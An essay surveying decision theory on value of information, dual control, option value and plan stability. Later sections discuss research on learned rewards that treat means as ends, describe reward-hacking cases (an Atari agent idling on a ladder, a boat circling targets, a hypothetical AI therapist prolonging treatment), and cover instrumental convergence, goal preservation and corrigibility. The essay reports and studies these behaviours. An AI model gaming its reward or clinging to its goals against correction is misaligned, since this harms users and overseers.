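The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which values an action by what it would indicate about the world as well as by what it would cause. Skyrms shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem. An experimenter has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that the subject would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that he would also take a second box holding $1,000. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that it contains the million. But he would refuse a free look inside, because after looking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and this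 would be evidence that the closed box was empty.

Good's agent has a single probability for each possibility. Some theorists hold that a rational agent may instead have a range, say between 0.3 and 0.7, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't hold for such agents under the plausible rules for choosing. Suppose the farmer knows that the crop suits nine fields in ten, and someone tells him the colour of the previous tenant's barn. He has no idea how barns relate to soil, so he considers every possible relation. Whether the barn is red or green, the probability that his field suits the crop could then be anything from 0 to 1. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) analyses problems with this structure, in which a cautious agent that has to guess ends up tossing a coin. The farmer would then be right half the time, but he would have been right nine times in ten if he had ignored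 the barn.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds that free information can have negative value for an agent of this kind if the agent has to act on what it learns. A farmer who can choose to ignore the barn is protected from this. These exceptions matter to the theory, but the farmer's usual difficulty is that he has no free test and must give up part of a harvest to learn anything.

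### Actions that teach as well as earn

Engineers have studied this trade-off since 1960, when Alexander Feldbaum introduced dual control. A controller is a rule or device that adjusts an input, such as the power to a heater, to keep a system close to a target. *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) describes Feldbaum's dual effect, in which the input changes both the system and how much the controller can learn about the parts it can't observe.

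Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, distinguish a controller that uses all the measurements taken so far from one that also accounts for future measurements. They compared several methods on a simulated two-step system in which the controller had to keep a quantity near zero while a constant force pushed it away. The strength and direction of the effect of the controller's input on that quantity were unknown.

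In one version of the problem, the controller's best estimate of this strength was zero. Four of the five methods applied no input at the first step, because on that estimate an input would have added to the cost and achieved nothing. But without an input they couldn't measure its effect, so their estimate was no better at the second step. Their average cost over 10,000 simulated runs was 24.10. The fifth method took into account what an input would reveal, so it applied one at the first step, and its average cost was 18.70. The best possible first input would have reduced the cost to 17.60.

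Bar-Shalom and Tse had every method make the best possible choice at the second step, given what it had learned by then. The whole difference between the methods therefore came from the first step, and replanning at the second step could not have removed it.

In the other six versions, the estimate wasn't zero, so a controller that ignored learning still applied some input and learned from it by accident. The controller also had reason to be cautious, because a strong input whose effect is poorly known can push the system far off target. In one of these versions, the probing method scored 15.07 and a simpler cautious method scored 14.55, where lower is better. Bar-Shalom and Tse conclude that no method is best in every case, and suggest that the short horizon helped the simpler ones.

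An exact solution has to treat the agent's beliefs as part of its situation, along with the fields and the money. Computer scientists call a decision problem written this way a Bayes-adaptive decision process. Bellman's equation then applies as before, except that each action can lead to a new belief as well as a new state of the world.

For the farmer, let p be the probability that the new crop suits his soil and n the number of seasons left. If the crop suits, trying it earns 14 a season from then on. If it doesn't, he loses 6 once and goes back. Trying it now is therefore worth

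14np + (10n − 6)(1 − p)

and the usual crop is worth 10n if he never tries the other. Trying is at least as good when

p ≥ 3/(2n + 3)

With one season left, a farmer who updates his beliefs should try the crop only if he thinks it has at least a 60% chance of suiting his soil. With ten seasons left, he should try it even if he thinks the chance is only 14%. A farmer with fixed beliefs requires 60% every season.

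This is easy to solve because he can only be unsure, sure that the crop suits, or sure that it doesn't. If the harvest also depended on the weather, each season would shift p by some amount, and he would have to plan for every value it might reach. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) equates Feldbaum's problem with planning over beliefs in machine learning, where researchers mostly work with approximations. *Adaptive dual control* calls the exact solution computationally intractable and describes a common substitute, a cautious controller with an added term that rewards it for improving its estimates.

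Exact answers exist for special cases. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, derives one for linear systems with a single input, where the controller has to prepare for the worst disturbances and parameters. His controller adds random variation to its input until it has enough data, then acts on its best estimate. Rantzer assumes that the controller already knows how the system behaves without input, which it could learn by observing. It can learn the effect of its input only by applying it, just as the farmer can learn about the new crop only by planting it.

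### Keeping the way back open

Suppose the farmer's usual crop is apples, and he would have to fell his trees to plant the new one. He could no longer go back, so the new crop would be worth 9 a season for ten seasons, or 90, and he should not plant it. The trial was worth 117 because he could return to his usual crop. He should pay up to 17 to keep that option, since without it he would stay with the apples and earn 100.

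The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, analysed irreversible choices of this kind in 1974. Someone deciding whether to build on wild land, for example, may later learn more about the land's value. If he uses the average of each uncertain benefit and assumes he will never learn more, he will be too ready to build, because he gives no weight to being able to decide later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business investment. A firm that can postpone an irreversible investment should sometimes wait, even if investing today would be profitable on average.

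Whether an agent should wait depends on where its information will come from. Suppose the farmer can keep his trees after all, and another farmer on the same soil is growing the new crop this season and will tell him how it goes. Then he should wait, because a season of apples followed by nine of the better crop is worth 10 + 9 × 12 = 118. But if nobody else will test the crop for him, he learns nothing by waiting and loses 2 on average for each season he delays the trial.

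A skill also has option value if the agent might use it later for something else. If the neighbour has only five seasons left on her lease, cheese would earn 46 and milk 50, so learning to make cheese would leave her 4 worse off. But she may get another ten-season lease afterwards. She would earn 140 on that lease if she already had the skill, and at most 116 if she had to learn it then. Learning now is therefore worthwhile if the probability of a second lease is at least 4/24, or one in six. If she judged the skill by the present lease alone, she would leave out what it could earn her on the next one.

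### A robot that chooses what to practise

In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Kumar, Silver and colleagues (2024) studied a robot that has to choose which of its many skills to improve. They used Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm. It already had skills such as grasping, placing and sweeping, but had to learn details such as how fast to sweep. It could practice whenever people had not given it a task.

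They define a skill's competence as the probability that it succeeds, and estimate a plan's chance of success by multiplying the competences of its skills. A plan that uses three skills with competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 works 36% of the time. Raising the 0.5 to 0.6 increases this to 43%, whereas raising the 0.8 to 0.9 increases it only to about 41%.

The robot estimates how good it is at each skill, how much one more practice would improve it, and how much that improvement would raise its success on the kinds of task people have given it. It then practises the skill with the largest benefit. It may need to plan how to get into position first. To practise sweeping two toys into a bin once, the robot had to carry out up to 19 skills in sequence.

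A robot that instead practises whatever fails most often can keep repeating something that never works. In one test, the robot had to get a ball to stay on a slanted table. The ball always rolled off the bare table, but the robot could put a ring down first and place the ball inside it. A robot that practised its worst skill kept putting the ball on the bare table. In three simulated environments, with ten runs of each method, the approach that Kumar and colleagues propose reached higher success rates with less practice than any of seven alternatives.

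Which skills it practised also depended on the task it expected. When the simulated task was to put two toys in a bin, it practised sweeping about 110 times per run and never practised dropping a toy in directly. When the task was to put away only one toy, it practised dropping about 306 times and never practised sweeping.

*Practice Makes Perfect* also reports five separate runs on the real robot for each of two tasks, with three test problems in each run.

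| Skill executions | Ball and ring: problems solved | Clearing up toys: problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 53% |
| 120 | 20% | 93% |
| 240 | 80% | 93% |

Each run took one to three hours. Kumar and colleagues didn't run any of the alternative methods on the real robot, so these figures show that the robot improved, but only the simulations show that this way of choosing skills was better than others.

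The robot also had an easier choice than the neighbour, because it practised in free time, whereas her practice costs 4 a season in lost milk money. It looked only one practice ahead, which Kumar and colleagues call "perhaps overly myopic" because practising one skill may make it quicker to practise another. The same limitation could be a problem for cheese-making, where the first season of learning does not immediately raise earnings.

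Optimism partly makes up for this. The robot starts by assuming that each skill works about nine times in ten, so it is willing to try untested skills and soon finds out which ones fail. If the farmer had started by assuming a 70% chance that the new crop suited his soil, he would have valued it at 11 a season and planted it without calculating the value of information. But unlike the full calculation, optimism would also lead him to plant it in his last season, when he could no longer use what he learned.

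### Uses nobody has thought of

All these calculations require a list of what the agent might learn or do. The neighbour could estimate the value of a second lease because she had thought of it, but she can't estimate the value of a use of cheese-making that has never occurred to her.

London and Mohseni study a case between the two, in which an agent knows its options but hasn't looked at them closely. An arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and at first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they want. London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, an agent gains in expectation by examining its options before choosing.

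The reason is much the same as in Good's theorem. Suppose that "grow the new crop", which the farmer values at 9, turns out to cover two ways of growing it, worth 12 and 6. Once he has told them apart, he can choose the one worth 12. He therefore gains even though London and Mohseni assume that he doesn't expect reflection to raise or lower his average estimate. But to work out the gain in advance, he needs probabilities for what he might find.

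London and Mohseni mention adding a catch-all option, "something I haven't considered", for actions the agent hasn't thought of. The agent splits this into specific options as it thinks of them. It still has to put a value on the catch-all, and might base that on its own record. If one in six of the skills the neighbour learned for a particular job later proved useful in another, she has a rough estimate of the chance that the next skill will too, even though she can't name the other job. The estimate may be poor if the next skill is very different from the earlier ones.

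London and Mohseni also describe two proposals for how an agent should revise its beliefs as it becomes aware of more possibilities. Richard Bradley's rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities when new ones appear. The traveller who hears of a ferry, for example, has no reason to rethink whether the bridge is more likely to be open or shut. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson propose that an agent's present probabilities should equal the average of those it expects to hold after its awareness has grown. By similar reasoning, a neighbour who fully expects to find more uses for cheese-making should give them some weight now.

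The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that the useful intermediate steps toward an ambitious goal, which they call stepping stones, often don't look like progress. For example, engineers developed vacuum tubes for other purposes, and the tubes later made early electronic computers possible. Lehman and Stanley also simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze with dead ends close to the goal. When the search favoured robots that ended up near the goal, it tended to get stuck in the dead ends. It did better when it ignored the goal and favoured robots that ended up somewhere new.

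This is good evidence that distance from a goal can be a misleading measure of progress, but weaker evidence for learning things at random. A maze has a limited number of places, so a search that keeps finding new ones will eventually reach the exit, but there are far more skills than anyone could try. The vacuum tube is also a favourable example, because people remember the inventions that led somewhere and forget most of those that didn't.

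### Preparing for too long

Since skill and knowledge help with almost any goal, an agent can always find a reason to acquire more of them. *P₂B* (short for "Plan to P₂B Better") generalizes this point. It claims that familiar instrumental goals such as gathering resources, improving oneself and staying in existence are all ways of bringing about more or better planning towards the agent's goal. Even looking up from a phone while walking through a building counts, because the person can then plan their next movement knowing where the door handle is. The essay concedes that its definitions are broad enough to make the claim nearly trivial, and offers it as a useful way of seeing what these goals have in common.

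The essay also discusses an agent that improves its planning for ever and never acts on its goal. Suppose that the farmer can either sow his land or spend the season improving the soil. If he sows now, he will earn 10 a season. Each season of improvement earns nothing but raises every later harvest by 3. Over ten seasons, k seasons of improvement followed by sowing earn

(10 + 3k) × (10 − k)

This is 100 if he sows at once, peaks at 133 if he first improves the soil for three seasons, and falls to 0 if he improves it all ten times.

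Without a deadline, he may never sow. If he owns the land forever and cares as much about distant harvests as near ones, another season of improvement always looks worthwhile, because he gives up one harvest and adds 3 to every later one. He can replan every spring, reach the same conclusion, and never earn anything. If he instead counts each season's income as worth 10% less than the season before, another season of improvement is worthwhile only while his harvest would be below 27, so he stops improving after six seasons.

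*P₂B* answers the problem with the rule that an agent should take an obvious action that leads directly to its goal when it sees one. Under this rule the farmer would sow, but in the first example he would also grow his usual crop for all ten seasons, since that crop is an obvious way to earn money and trying the other is a way to learn. To avoid both mistakes, he has to compare what he would give up now with what he would gain over the seasons he has left.

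| Seasons left | Usual crop or milk | Try the new crop once | Learn to make cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 21 | 12 |
| 5 | 50 | 57 | 46 |
| 6 | 60 | 69 | 60 |
| 10 | 100 | 117 | 116 |
| 20 | 200 | 237 | 256 |

The trial is worthwhile even with only two seasons left, while the skill needs more than six to be profitable. Over twenty seasons, the skill earns more than the trial does on average. An agent that misjudges its horizon can therefore lose money by learning. If the neighbour expects ten seasons but loses her lease after four, she earns 32 from cheese instead of the 40 she could have earned from milk.

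Xiang and Gershman's planner stops practising when more skill would no longer increase its reward. In one simulation, they rewarded only tasks above a threshold of difficulty, with no extra reward for harder ones. The planner improved until it could pass the threshold and then stopped. When they made it discount future rewards more heavily, it still practised for an easy threshold but not for a hard one. They also simulated an agent that found improvement rewarding in itself, which kept practising after it passed the threshold.

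## When a means is pursued as an end

If an agent finds improvement rewarding in itself, nothing it learns about its tasks can give it a reason to stop practising. Other subgoals can also become rewarding in themselves. Suppose the traveller has bought so many permits over the years that she now values getting a new one for its own sake at 15, while a permit still costs 10.

Then the bridge collapses and p falls to 0. If she takes the pass without a permit, she gets 60. If she first buys a permit she can't use, she gets 60 − 10 + 15 = 65. Buying also leaves her at least 5 better off at every other value of p, so no news about the bridge will stop her from queuing for a permit.

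By her present wants she has chosen correctly, so her plan isn't stale in the strict sense. But if we count only what she wanted in the first place, she gets 50 when she could have had 60. She can't recover the 10 by reconsidering, because the 15 is now part of the sum. (A cached value in a learning algorithm can be just as outdated, but recalculating it from an accurate world model would correct it.)

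### Three states

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much damage a small mistake of this kind can do. Its agent receives a reward at every step and tries to maximise its average reward. The true reward measures what a person wants for its own sake. The agent doesn't know it, so it maximises a learned reward, an estimate of the true one.

The example has three states, and in each of them the agent can move or stay.

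| State | True reward per step | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | It reaches the subgoal with probability ε, and otherwise remains | It remains |
| Subgoal | −1 | It reaches the terminal goal | It remains |
| Terminal goal | M | It returns to the common state | It returns to the common state |

Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one at the subgoal and one at the terminal goal. In those 102 steps it earns −1 + 20 = 19, or about 0.19 a step, which is the best it can do. The worst policy is to go to the subgoal and stay there, which earns −1 a step.

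If the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the subgoal a reward of 1 instead of −1, an agent that always moves will expect a total reward of 21 for every 102 steps.

| Policy | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay at the subgoal | 1 | −1 |

The agent therefore stays at the subgoal forever, which is the worst policy under the true reward. The learned reward for the terminal goal is still 20 times the reward for the subgoal, but the agent can collect a reward of 1 at every step by staying at the subgoal, and a reward of 20 only about once every 102 steps by pursuing the terminal goal. Any learned reward above roughly 0.2 for the subgoal has the same effect.

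### Mixing reward with value

The subgoal has the lowest reward of the three states, but it has a high value because of what follows it. For an agent that can run forever, Marklund and colleagues define a state's value as how far the rewards from then on exceed the long-run average. An agent at the subgoal is 100 steps ahead of one that has just arrived in the common state, and each step is worth 0.186 on average, so the subgoal's value is 18.6 higher.

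| State | True reward | Value, relative to the common state |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Subgoal | −1 | 18.6 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.8 |

A learned reward conflates the two when it is a mixture of them. In the paper's definition, r is the true reward, V is the value under the best policy, r̂ is the learned reward, and

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V

for some constant k, some positive c, and some β above 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k only change the scale, which makes no difference to which policy is best. The number β is the degree of conflation.

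At β = 0.1, the subgoal's learned reward is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6, or about 0.96. Giving the subgoal a reward of 1 is therefore equivalent to a conflation of about β = 0.1. Even at β = 0.061, the agent would prefer to stay at the subgoal.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any positive β, the agent will follow the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In this example, the agent switches to the worst policy when β exceeds roughly 1/M + ε. With M at 1,000 and ε at 1/1,000, a conflation of about 0.2% is enough.

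### How learning from choices mixes them

Someone who watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream can't tell whether she likes vegetables or wants to be healthy. A helpful assistant should look for healthier ice cream if she only wants to be healthy, but cook vegetables more often if she likes them.

Designers often face this problem when they train an agent on human preferences. In a common method, a person looks at pairs of short records of behaviour and says which is better, and a program then finds the rewards that best explain the answers. The program assumes that the person adds up the rewards within each record. But a person may also consider where each record ends and what is likely to follow. Marklund and colleagues model such a person with

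P(first record chosen) = σ(R₁ + V₁ − R₂ − V₂)

where R is the total reward in a record before its final state, V is the value of that final state, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The standard program has no V in its model.

Suppose both records start in the common state and last one step. One ends at the subgoal and the other in the common state. The person prefers the first because its final state is worth 18.6 more. The program models her preference using only rewards, so it estimates that the subgoal's reward is 18.6 higher than the common state's, when it is actually 1 lower.

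With unlimited comparisons of this kind linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). The agent then stays at the subgoal for ever whenever M is above a threshold, which is only about 1.01 when ε is 1/100. For longer records, the program learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be just as harmful, but their proof covers only single steps.

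The person in this model has correct beliefs, and the program has copied them into the reward. If the road from the subgoal to the terminal goal later closes, the agent can discover this and correct its world model, but its learned reward for the subgoal is still 18.6 higher than for the common state. The agent would therefore keep going to the subgoal, although the person would stop.

### Where the mistake does harm

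Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflating means with ends. First, some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Second, the agent can often visit other states that have a high value but a reward well below average.

The traveller loses only 10 per trip if the office sells her one permit each time. If it sells her as many as she wants, and she likes the tenth as much as the first, each purchase is worth a net 5 to her, so she keeps buying permits and never continues her trip.

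Something similar seems to have happened in a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, which trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to fetch a key. It can finish the level only once, because that ends the game, but it can stay on the ladder indefinitely. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, which suggests conflation, though a recording of one game can't rule out other faults in the reward. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved back and forth under a window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect inside. Sometimes it did jump but missed, apparently because the learned reward was also high when it nearly caught him. Marklund and colleagues treat this as a separate fault.

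Designers can make the same mistake when they write rewards by hand. In a boat-racing game, they rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle through the same targets without finishing the lap. Another agent, which learned to ride a simulated bicycle, received a reward for getting closer to its destination, so it rode in circles.

Rewards for progress do help agents learn faster, and in 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to add them without changing which policy is best. The agent gains a bonus when it enters a more promising state and loses the bonus when it leaves, so riding in a circle earns nothing overall. Another option is to reward each action by its advantage, which is how much worse it is than the best action available. At the subgoal, moving has an advantage of 0 and staying has an advantage of −1.19, so the agent moves on. But in a 2024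 study by Bradley Knox and colleagues, agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist may begin by asking the patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then gradually extend the time. If a program learns its reward from choices between transcripts, it may learn to reward the short abstentions themselves. A cured patient stops coming, which ends the reward, so the program earns the most by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. The company could correct this when it noticed, but the program might then start repeating some other stage of the treatment.

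The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorem applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem for future work, and say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They show that slight conflation can ruin an agent's behaviour, but not how often it does.

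### How people come to want the means

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport described a human version, which he called functional autonomy. He held that an adult's motives grow out of earlier ones but can become independent of them. A sailor may first value the sea because he earns his living there. Years later, as a rich banker who no longer needs the wages, he still longs for the sea. Allport was arguing against psychologists who explained adult motives by the drives that first produced them.

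The example is suggestive, but the banker may have enjoyed the sea for other reasons all along, such as the company or the danger. To show that a motive has become independent, a researcher must rule out every other benefit that still supports it. Experiments on animal habits allow more control, because the experimenter can make the original reward worthless and see whether the animal keeps up the behavior.

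In his 2007 essay "Lost Purposes", Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses activities that continue after people have lost sight of what they were for. One of his examples is education, where students may learn material to pass an examination and then forget it. Such a student may not have confused a means with an end, since she may want the certificate only to get a job, and studying for the examination may be the best way to earn it. The people who designed the course wanted her to know the subject, and that is the purpose that has been lost. An institution can therefore pursue a means as though it were an end even when everyone in it is pursuing their own goals sensibly. This is harder to correct than one person's mistake, because telling the student that she will forget the material gives her no reason to study differently.

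In *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis models how means become ends inside a single mind. He starts with an agent that evolution, machine training, or a similar process has shaped through small improvements. The agent first acquires heuristics, simple rules for how to act in a certain kind of situation. A heuristic survives because following it tends to bring reward, but the agent doesn't represent that reason anywhere.

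Later the agent develops a general ability to plan using its world model. The planner can't read the heuristics directly, so it observes when they activate, imagines how they would respond in other situations, and infers the goal each one serves. A heuristic for playing chess deals only with the game, so the planner will infer the goal of winning at chess, even if winning mattered only because it brought some other reward. The planner then pursues the inferred goal by new methods, so what began as a means becomes one of the goals it plans for.

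In Ruthenis's model, an agent that discards its heuristics and plans directly for the original reward loses knowledge that its world model lacks. Suppose the traveller follows ten old family rules for mountain journeys, none of which she can explain, and gives up 2 units of reward a year to follow each one. Nine are obsolete, but the tenth keeps her off a slope where she would otherwise lose 50 units a year on average. If she drops all ten, she saves 20 and loses 50. She would do better to find out what each rule was for, and then drop the nine obsolete ones.

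Ruthenis calls this a toy model and supports it with reasoning instead of experiments. But it explains why an agent might sensibly keep a subgoal that it can't justify. When a traveller can't say why she avoids a slope or wants a permit, an observer can't tell whether the subgoal still makes sense.

### Subgoals that give way

An agent that pursues something only as a means has reasons to limit how it pursues it. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, John Wentworth and David Lorell use the example of someone whose only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake. If the oven melts after the cake is done, he doesn't mind. But if he runs out of cocoa powder and has to go and get some, he cares about the oven and about not breaking the eggs on his way out, because he'll need them when he comes back. The subgoal of getting cocoa includes an unstated condition not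 to make the other subgoals much harder.

The conditions are broader in a restaurant with several chefs. Each chef wants the restaurant to succeed and doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so he avoids wasting ingredients that might be useful for any dish. He also puts the eggs where the others expect to find them. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. They suggest building an AI with no terminal goal, which would pursue its tasks as if they were subgoals and avoid interfering with what most other agents need.

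Someone who wants cocoa in order to bake a cake has a reason to protect the eggs. If breaking them makes the cake less likely, a plan that breaks them is worth less on the ordinary calculation of value. Someone who stored the means as an end, and wanted cocoa for its own sake, would have no reason to protect the eggs or to stop when he had enough cocoa.

Readers of the essay raised several objections to its second part. One pointed out that the chefs cooperate because they share a final aim, so the example doesn't show that an agent would be considerate towards people who want something else. The same reader expected an agent with only generally useful subgoals to turn everything it could into batteries, computers and robots. A commenter replied that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with most other agents' subgoals. This reply depends on stating the conditions precisely, and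 the commenter admitted that they are still only a rough mental picture.

Another reader suggests that an agent could give everything it uses an internal price. If the trip for cocoa meant breaking the eggs, the agent would subtract what the eggs were worth to the rest of the plan from the value of the trip. Unlike a fixed rule against breaking eggs, this would allow exceptions. But as the first reader answers, some harms, such as damage to the agent's reputation, may be too hard to price, and the agent might do better to be cautious about those.

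### Whether an agent may drop an end

Once a means has become an end, the agent might get rid of it by ceasing to want it. Suppose the traveller who likes permits could take a pill to stop liking them. With the bridge gone, she would get 60 if she took the pill and, by her present wants, 65 if she didn't, so she has no reason to take it.

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. One of these is to keep their present final goals, because an agent whose final goals change will stop working toward the old ones.

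Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject this claim in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument concerns only means-rationality. Suppose that on Monday the traveller wants to be in the town on Tuesday, but she gives up this goal on Monday night and stays at home on Tuesday. She isn't failing to pursue her goal on Tuesday, because she no longer has it. On Monday, while she still had the goal, she hadn't yet failed to reach the town.

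The obvious reply is that she made her mistake on Monday night, when she still wanted to be in the town and keeping that goal was a necessary means of getting there. Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational to deprive oneself of a means one will need. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time she fails to reach the town, she will no longer have the goal of being there. A critic can answer that the irrationality lies in neglecting the means rather than in the later failure, and that she neglected it while she still had the goal.

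The disagreement depends on what it is to have a goal. Some wants matter only while they last. A person who wants lunch because she is hungry loses nothing if the hunger passes. But a person who wants her children to be safe doesn't think a pill that stopped her caring would be as good as their safety. The traveller can give up her goal without loss if it is of the first kind, but if it is of the second, giving it up lowers her expected utility by 60, according to the calculation she used on Monday. Southan and colleagues are right that "take the means to your ends" doesn't settle which kind a goal has to be. They claim only that dropping a goal isn't a failure of means-rationality, not that agents will do it.

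Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is closer to Bostrom on this point. He imagines an agent whose desires, which assign a number to every way the world could turn out, are drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks whether an action of a certain kind has a better than 1/n chance of being chosen from n options. He finds a bias towards keeping its desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but none towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources, which are also on Bostrom's list.

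A simple example shows the reason for the bias. Suppose an agent will choose between two roads tomorrow. It will take the road it now prefers if it keeps its desires, but only half the time if random new desires replace them. So whichever road it prefers today, keeping its current desires makes it more likely to satisfy them.

A critic objected online that Gallow's decision problems leave out the kinds of action on Bostrom's list. Gallow answered that he was trying to prove something about every decision problem, not one in particular, and that he started with single choices to introduce the ideas before extending them to sequences of choices.

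Gallow's result doesn't strictly contradict Southan and colleagues, because an agent can be more likely to do something even if rationality doesn't require it. But Gallow scores whole outcomes by the desires the agent has when it chooses, and Southan and colleagues say means-rationality doesn't require this.

His bias also doesn't hold in every case. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it changes the agent's goal to pressing the right button, and pressing that one changes the goal back. The agent can't do what it wants without letting its goal change. The traveller could be in a similar position. Suppose the only road out of her village goes past the permit office, and she knows that once she stops there she'll buy nine permits and miss her chance to reach the town. She would gain 45 from the permits, but with the pill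 she would walk past and get 60 from the trip, so she should take the pill even by her present wants.

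## Reasons to keep a plan after beliefs change

A traveller who queues for a permit after hearing that the bridge is probably shut may like permits for their own sake, or she may have failed to reconsider whether this one is still worth queuing for. If she didn't reconsider, she may have been right not to. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent shouldn't reconsider its plans every time its beliefs change, even though it will sometimes miss a better plan as a result.

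### What plans are for

Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger plans that people fill in as they go. His *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons for forming intentions in advance instead of deciding when the time comes. People often have little time to think at the moment of action, and they need to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions.

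Bratman gives the example of his own plan to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. One way to get to the airport is the afternoon limousine, but he has arranged to see an old friend then, so he rules it out without weighing its merits and compares only the taxi and the bus. He can do this because he treats the flight and the meeting as settled. If he reconsidered both whenever he thought about transport, he would have far more to compare.

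The philosopher Donald Davidson likened an intention to an interim report. On his view, it records what seems best given what the person now believes, and if those beliefs turn out to be wrong, there is generally no reason to act on the intention. Bratman thinks this overlooks how much else comes to depend on a plan. The traveller's sister, for example, may have agreed to meet her at the far end of the bridge. If the traveller switches to the pass, she has to plan a new route and get word to her sister.

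### Which news should reopen a plan

If the traveller comes to believe that she can't reach the town by the bridge road, she has to reconsider, because she can't rationally intend to do what she believes is impossible. News that the bridge has a fine view, on the other hand, only adds to the case for her plan. Bratman is mainly interested in news that weakens the case for a plan without making the plan impossible, as the hiker's report of a flood does. In his example, someone arrives at the theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than he expected, or learns on the way that he could hear a string quartet instead.

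The value of thinking about such news depends on whether the agent would change its plan and how much it would gain. Suppose rethinking her route takes the traveller 3 units of time and trouble.

| Her situation | Bridge | Pass | Gain from switching | Gain after the cost of rethinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p falls to 0.7, no permit yet | 68 | 60 | None | −3 |
| p falls to 0.2, permit already bought | 58 | 60 | 2 | −1 |
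| p falls to 0.2, no permit yet | 48 | 60 | 12 | 9 |

If she already has the permit when p falls to 0.2, her plan is stale, but she would spend 3 on reconsidering it to save 2. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if she doesn't have the permit.

The traveller can't use this table to decide whether to think, because filling it in is the thinking she wants to avoid. Bratman says that people therefore rely mostly on habits, such as stopping when something looks like a serious problem and otherwise carrying on. In his two-tier view, a habit is reasonable if it does well enough at helping the person get what she wants in the long run, even if it isn't the best possible habit, and a particular choice is reasonable if it follows from a reasonable habit. So if a reasonable habit leads the traveller to carry on, carrying on is reasonable, even if rethinking would have been better on that occasion.

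A habit of keeping plans also makes an agent predictable, which helps other people and the agent itself to coordinate around what it will do later. People are more willing to arrange lunch with a friend who rarely cancels, and a writer has more reason to make early sacrifices for a book if he knows he won't reconsider writing it at every setback. An agent would miss these benefits if it counted only the time and trouble of reconsidering on a given day.

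### The charge of rule-worship

J. J. C. Smart raised a problem for two-tier views in ethics. Rule utilitarians choose moral rules by their consequences, then judge particular acts by the rules. Suppose someone on a desert island has made a promise to a dying person, and breaking the promise would have the best consequences. A rule utilitarian may say he should still keep it. Smart called this "superstitious rule-worship", because the rule was justified only by its consequences. The same objection applies to the traveller's habits. If she values a habit only for what it gets her, she seems to have no reason to follow it when she can see that breaking it would get her more.

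Bratman responds by limiting what habits can justify. Once it is obvious to the traveller that reconsidering would be worthwhile, she has to reconsider, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgement. She may therefore be reasonable to stay in the queue if she believes that p is 0.2 and hasn't thought about what that means for her route, but not if she sees that the pass is clearly better.

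Under this limit, the traveller loses little of the benefit of saved effort, because by the time it is obvious that she should switch, she has already done most of the thinking. She loses more of the benefit of coordination, because her sister would be better off if the traveller came by the bridge even after seeing that another route was better for herself.

Bratman suggests that the designer of an artificial planner could do without the limit. The designer wants the rules that work best in the long run and doesn't have to decide, while carrying out a plan, whether to follow them. But Smart's problem arises for any agent that tries to justify both its rules and its particular acts. A machine that could examine its own rules this way would seem to face it too.

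In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) accepts that the practical benefits of planning don't fully explain why someone should stick to a plan on a particular occasion. Critics such as Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny doubt that there is a reason to keep one's plans coherent just for the sake of coherence, and Kolodny has written dismissively of "psychic tidiness". Bratman answers that stable plans are part of governing one's own life over time. He adds that a person can revise a lower-level plan in response to new information and still govern her own life, because her higher-level plan continues. The traveller who takes the pass after hearing about the flood is still carrying out her plan to reach the town, so Bratman's argument gives her no reason to keep to the bridge.

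### Temptation and new facts

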